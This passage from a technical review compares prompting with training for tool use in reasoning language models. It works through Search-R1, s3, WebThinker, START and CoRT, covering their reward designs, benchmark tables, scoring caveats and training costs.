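None of the main experiments on tool calls inside a reasoning trace includes Toolformer or Gorilla. Both date from 2023 and use base models that could not reason at length. Comparing them with a prompted reasoning model from 2025 would mostly measure how much base models had improved. Papers that train a newer model to call tools and compare it with a prompted one provide better evidence.

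If a prompted model and a trained model start from the same weights and have the same tools, the difference in their scores comes from the training. Often the prompted model is smaller, or the untrained model has no tool, so the difference has several causes.

### How Search-R1 learns to search

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to search by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples of searching. Their search loop resembles Search-o1's. The model reasons, writes a query between two markers and receives three passages from Wikipedia. If its output contains neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

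Training repeats three steps:

1. The model answers a batch of questions, with at most four turns for each.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so good queries earn nothing by themselves and extra searches cost nothing.
3. The training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in traces that did better than expected and lowers it in those that did worse.

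The third step has a complication, because the harness wrote part of each trace. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the calculation, which they call loss masking. For one trace, training tries to increase

(1/*N*) ∑ min(*r*ₜ · *A*ₜ, clip(*r*ₜ, 0.8, 1.2) · *A*ₜ),

where the sum covers only the *N* tokens that the model wrote. Here *r*ₜ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the trace. *A*ₜ, the advantage, is positive if the trace turned out better than a second network had predicted. The clip function keeps *r*ₜ between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a single batch cannot change the model too much. If *A*ₜ is 0.4 and *r*ₜ has already reached 1.5, the smaller term is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, and raising the token's probability further gains nothing.

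If the model writes 200 tokens and two searches insert 500 tokens each (invented figures), five sixths of the training calculation would concern Wikipedia's wording unless a mask excluded the inserted text. After a correct answer, training without the mask would push the model to write such passages itself. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven sets of factual questions with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it.

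The model searched more often as training went on. In one printed trace, it was asked where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. The first search led to Britney Spears and the second gave McComb, Mississippi. The model then searched for McComb's location, though it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues describe this as the model checking its own work, but the reward also did not penalize extra searches.

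### Search-R1 against a prompted baseline

The paper includes Search-o1's method as a baseline but runs it on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models instead of a reasoning model. The table gives the average exact-match percentage over the seven question sets.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Search-o1's method | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
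| One search up front | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |

With 7 billion weights, training more than doubled the score of the prompted method. The fourth and fifth rows come from models trained on the same questions, so the difference between them, 7 to 16 points, shows how much of the gain depended on having the search engine. The 41% improvement that Jin and colleagues highlight is relative to a single search up front, the strongest baseline at that size.

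The prompted row is a poor measure of what prompting can do. The 7-billion-weight model did worse with Search-o1's method than the 3-billion-weight model did, which suggests that the row mostly reflects how well each small model handled the prompt. Search-o1 was designed for a model that already writes long traces, and on QwQ-32B-Preview it averaged 45.5% on six of these seven question sets. On the same six, the 7-billion-weight Search-o1 baseline averages 21.9%, and Search-R1 averages 42.7% with 7 billion weights and 47.8% with 14 billion. These figures come from different papers with different search engines, so they don't show that a prompted 32-billion-weight reasoning model performs as well as a trained model half its size, but they do show that Search-o1 can score about 22% or 45% depending on the model it is used with.

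Ye and colleagues probably reused the weak baseline's results. Their averages for the frozen Qwen2.5-7B, with and without Search-o1's method, exactly match the averages of Search-R1's published results on five of its datasets. These averages should therefore not count as separate evidence against prompting.

### Short answers and exact matches

Part of Search-R1's lead comes from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama" when the reference is "Barack Obama". Search-R1's reward trains the model to answer in the shortest form, and a prompted model receives no such training.

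In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the same systems by exact match and by a looser measure, which counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or if a language model judged that it did. The looser measure agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of samples, while exact match agreed on only 15.8%.

| System, with 7 billion weights | Exact match | Looser score |
|---|---|---|
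| Qwen2.5 with one search up front | 13.9% | 48.5% |
| Search-R1 | 43.6% | 52.7% |

The lead shrinks from about 30 points to about 4. Some applications need short answers in a fixed form, but a prompt or a few lines of code can often produce them with less compute than training.

### Training only the searcher

Jiang and colleagues also tried a compromise between prompting and training, in which they trained a small model to search and used a frozen model to write the answer. The small model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, writes queries, selects useful documents and decides when to stop searching. The frozen model then receives the question and the selected documents.

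The searcher's reward is

accuracy with its documents − accuracy with the top three results for the original question.

The training set included only questions that the frozen model got wrong with those top three results, so the second term is always zero. The searcher earns a point only by finding something that a single plain search missed. Training took about 2,400 examples, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1.

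The next table compares document sources. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the answers in every row, and the table reports the looser kind of score. None of the systems had medical training questions.

| Who found the documents | General questions | Medical, from Wikipedia | Medical, from a wider collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the original question | 51.1% | 65.1% | 74.6% |
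| Search-o1's method, 14 billion weights | 53.3% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
| Search-R1, 7 billion weights | 57.8% | 63.5% | 71.8% |
| s3, 7 billion weights | 58.9% | 68.3% | 76.6% |

Both trained searchers beat the prompted one on general questions, although the prompted searcher had twice as many weights. On medical questions, Search-R1, which had been trained on general trivia, did worse than the prompted searcher and even worse than a single plain search. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to shallow rules or memorised formats. The skills of the searcher they trained transferred to medical questions, so the failure came from how Search-R1 was trained rather than from training in general.

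This baseline is also a weakened version of Search-o1, because a different model wrote the answer from the collected documents. Claude 3 Haiku got 50.3% of the general questions right by reasoning step by step without search, which limited how much the documents could help.

### WebThinker before and after training

*WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a much fairer test, measuring the same harness for QwQ-32B with the frozen model and after training. The harness gives the model a search tool that starts a separate run of the same model, which can search again or follow links from page to page before reporting back.

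For training, the model attempted each task several times, and the team paired the attempts. The team preferred a correct attempt to a wrong one. Between two correct attempts, it preferred the one with fewer tool calls, or a clearly shorter one if the number of calls was equal. Direct preference optimization then raised the probability of the preferred attempts relative to the others. The team did this twice, sampling new attempts from the improved model the second time.

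GAIA tests assistants on multi-step tasks, WebWalkerQA has questions whose answers lie deep inside websites, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic fields.

| System | GPQA | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, no search | 64.1% | 22.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Search-o1, 32 billion weights | 67.2% | 39.8% | 34.1% | 10.8% |
| WebThinker, frozen model | 68.7% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 13.0% |
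| WebThinker, after training | 70.7% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 15.8% |

Training raised scores on all four tests, by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points. The gains on GPQA and GAIA were four correct answers each, out of 198 and 103 questions, and could easily be chance. The gains of 31 answers on WebWalkerQA and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam are more convincing. But some of the training tasks came from WebWalkerQA, so the model may have improved there because it was familiar with that kind of question.

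On WebWalkerQA, the harness and prompt alone raised the score by about 38 points, and training added fewer than 5. Removing only the page-exploring tool from the trained system lowered the average over the four tests from 45.4% to 38.3%, while removing only the training lowered it to 42.1%, so for this model the tool improved results more than training did. Training made almost no difference to the long reports the system can also write, which two other models rated 8.0 out of 10 before training and 8.1 after.

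The frozen approach did not suit every model. Before reinforcement learning, Li, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 7,800 traces from the QwQ version, to make their tool use stable. Search-o1's simpler method had worked on the 32-billion-weight model of these three without any training. WebThinker is more demanding, since the model has to manage several tools, including ones for drafting and editing a report.

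### START with and without training

Of these systems, only START has published results for the same reasoning model without tools, with inserted hints, and after training. Li, Xue and colleagues ran QwQ-32B-Preview with and without hints on about 40,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 programming problems, and kept 12,000 traces from problems it solved only with a hint. Fine-tuning on these traces produced a model that could call Python without hints. This model attempted every problem 16 times, and the team fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview again on its correct solutions, using at most one per problem.

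They also trained a control. This was QwQ-32B-Preview fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the same problems, written without tools.

| Version | GPQA | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 58.1% | 90.6% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Control, trained without tools | 58.5% | 91.8% | 82.5% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 42.1% |
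| Untrained, three rounds of hints | 59.6% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 42.0% |
| START, no hints | 63.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 66.7% | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| START, three rounds of hints | 61.6% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The control barely differs from the untrained model, so extra practice on the problems does not explain START's lead. The lead must come from having Python and learning to use it, and the hinted row helps separate these two causes. On the 40 AMC 2023 problems, hints gave the untrained model five more correct answers, and training added one more. On LiveCodeBench, hints barely helped, and START solved about six more problems than the hinted model. Training therefore seems to matter most when the model has to test and repair its own code, where the fixed hint worked poorly.

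The hinted model beat START only on AIME 2025, by 53.3% to 47.1%, a gap of about two problems out of 30. It also had more thinking time. When START received the same three rounds of hints, it scored 60.0%, and under equal conditions it is ahead on all six tests.

START's reported overall gain of 5.9 points on LiveCodeBench is safer to rely on than its gain on medium-difficulty problems. The score on medium problems reportedly rose from 46.0% to 84.6%, while the score on easy problems stayed the same and the score on hard ones rose by two points. A jump that large on medium problems would have raised the overall score by more than 5.9 points, unless only about one problem in seven was of medium difficulty.

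The closest thing to a direct comparison of prompting and training on one reasoning model comes from GPQA. Search-o1, which gave the frozen QwQ-32B-Preview a search engine, and START, which paired a trained version of the same model with Python, both scored 63.6%. START did better in physics (80.0% against 77.9%), Search-o1 did better in biology (78.9% against 68.4%), and they tied in chemistry. Li, Xue and colleagues attribute the differences to physics needing more calculation and biology more knowledge, though the biology gap is only about two questions. Choosing a suitable tool for the subject may have mattered as much as training the model.

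### CoRT's trained models

In CoRT, Li, Tang and colleagues trained models on the two kinds of Python traces described earlier, those begun with an opening sentence and those with hints placed by hand. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Tools | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before training | No | 77.5% |
| After training on 800 opening-sentence traces | Yes | 81.8% |
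| After training on 30 hand-edited traces | Yes | 77.8% |
| After training on 830 traces, most of them filtered from the previous model's output | Yes | 81.3% |
| QwQ-32B, no CoRT training | No | 82.2% |

The gain of about four points combines the effects of Python and training, because the table has no untrained model with Python. The START results suggest that the two effects can be similar in size. QwQ-32B, a different model of the same size, did slightly better without any tool than all of CoRT's large models did. The clearer benefit of CoRT's hand-edited traces is the shorter reasoning described earlier.

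The team lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on the large model, so they applied it to one with 1.5 billion weights. Its average rose from 48.1% without tools to 50.5% after fine-tuning on traces with code, and to 58.3% after reinforcement learning. Most of that rise may have little to do with tools, because DeepScaleR, a model of the same size that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning without tools, averaged 56.3%.

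A small penalty for broken code raised the small model's score on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 43.1%. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 if every program in the response failed. A penalty of 0.5 made the results worse, perhaps because it discouraged the model from writing code.

### Training a model to call tools less often

Accuracy is only one aim of training. Sun and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would teach models when a tool is unnecessary, using the 900 When2Tool tasks that had trained their probe. If the model could solve a task without tools, the training example was its direct answer. Otherwise, it was a full run with tool calls. Fine-tuning took hours on four GPUs.

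| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 91.0% | 2,709 | 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 91.3% | 2,118 | 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 81.7% | 3,708 | 3,777 |

All three models became two to three percentage points more accurate on the 2,250 test tasks, but only the smallest made noticeably fewer calls. Increasing the training data to 6,000 examples did not help. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 90.0%, and its calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, barely changed either figure.

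A likely reason is that the decision to call a tool takes up only a few tokens of each training example, so the model mostly learns to write better answers. Sun and colleagues note that a stronger training objective might work. Training can reduce tool use when the objective directly targets unnecessary calls, as it did in SMART's fine-tuning and the reward in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*.

### Why scores from different papers don't combine

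The same frozen model can score very differently in two papers. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview without tools scored 83.2% in the Search-o1 paper and 90.6% in the START paper. This 7.4-point difference is larger than most of the training gains reported above. Possible causes include differences in the prompt, sampling method, length limit and answer-checking code.

In the experiment that produced Search-o1's published MATH500 score of 86.4%, searching improved QwQ-32B-Preview's result by about three points. The START paper's main table copies that score and places it near the START team's own measurement of the untrained model, 90.6%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that searching made the model worse at mathematics.

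Differences between a model's scores are more reliable within one paper than across papers, because the same team ran both methods with the same settings. They can still reflect unequal effort, since researchers usually spend more time improving their own method than the baseline.

### Results on newer models

The experiments above use models from late 2024 and 2025, and some of the benchmarks are no longer very useful. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to use tools, scored 98.4% on AIME 2024 in spring 2025, compared with 66.7% for START.

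Comparisons from 2026 still rely mostly on small open-weight models and, like earlier ones, favor training over prompting. In *ToolSearcher*, reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B better at searching for tools. TInR beat a frozen model that read retrieved tool descriptions, but this is weaker evidence because the two had different base models.

Outside researchers can't run the same test on leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies train their models to use tools and don't release versions without that training. The closest substitute is to prompt a tool-trained model to use an unfamiliar format. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse with such a format on *MCPVerse*, but a model that had never learned another format might respond differently.

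### Cost, new tools and portability

The amount of computing needed for training varies widely. The START team used 32 A100 GPUs, and the WebThinker team used 32 of the faster H100s. Small search models can need much less. On five A100s, Jiang and colleagues measured training times of 3,780 minutes for Search-R1 and 114 minutes for their own searcher, or about 315 and 9.5 GPU-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $630 and $19. The 114 minutes cover only the 20 training steps and exclude the time the team spent running the frozen model on about 170,000 questions to find the ones it got wrong.

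The data is often the larger expense. Every method here needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks are plentiful for trivia and mathematics but scarce for topics like a company's refund policy.

Training can pay for itself if the trained model uses fewer tokens per question. CoRT's 32-billion-parameter model used about 7,000 fewer tokens per AIME problem than QwQ-32B. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million tokens, that saves $0.0035 per problem, so it would take 180,000 problems to recover a training cost of $630. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a tool for one department might never reach it.

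Prompting makes it easier to add new tools. START learned to use only Python, and Search-R1 only a search engine, so each further tool would require another training run, whereas a prompted model would need a new description.

A prompt can be used with any model, but it may not have the same effect on each. Search-o1's instructions raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score on 2WikiMultihopQA but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. A trained component can transfer better if it is separate from the model that answers. Jiang and colleagues trained their searcher with one frozen model and used it unchanged with two others, including Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights they could not access. The searcher had the highest average score on general questions with all three models.

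A model trained to use tools becomes outdated when its base model does. In CoRT's comparison, QwQ-32B without tools scored 65.3% on AIME 2025, against 47.1% for START, which was built on QwQ-32B's predecessor. A team using a prompt and a harness could have switched to QwQ-32B the day it came out, while the START team would have had to repeat the training on the new model.
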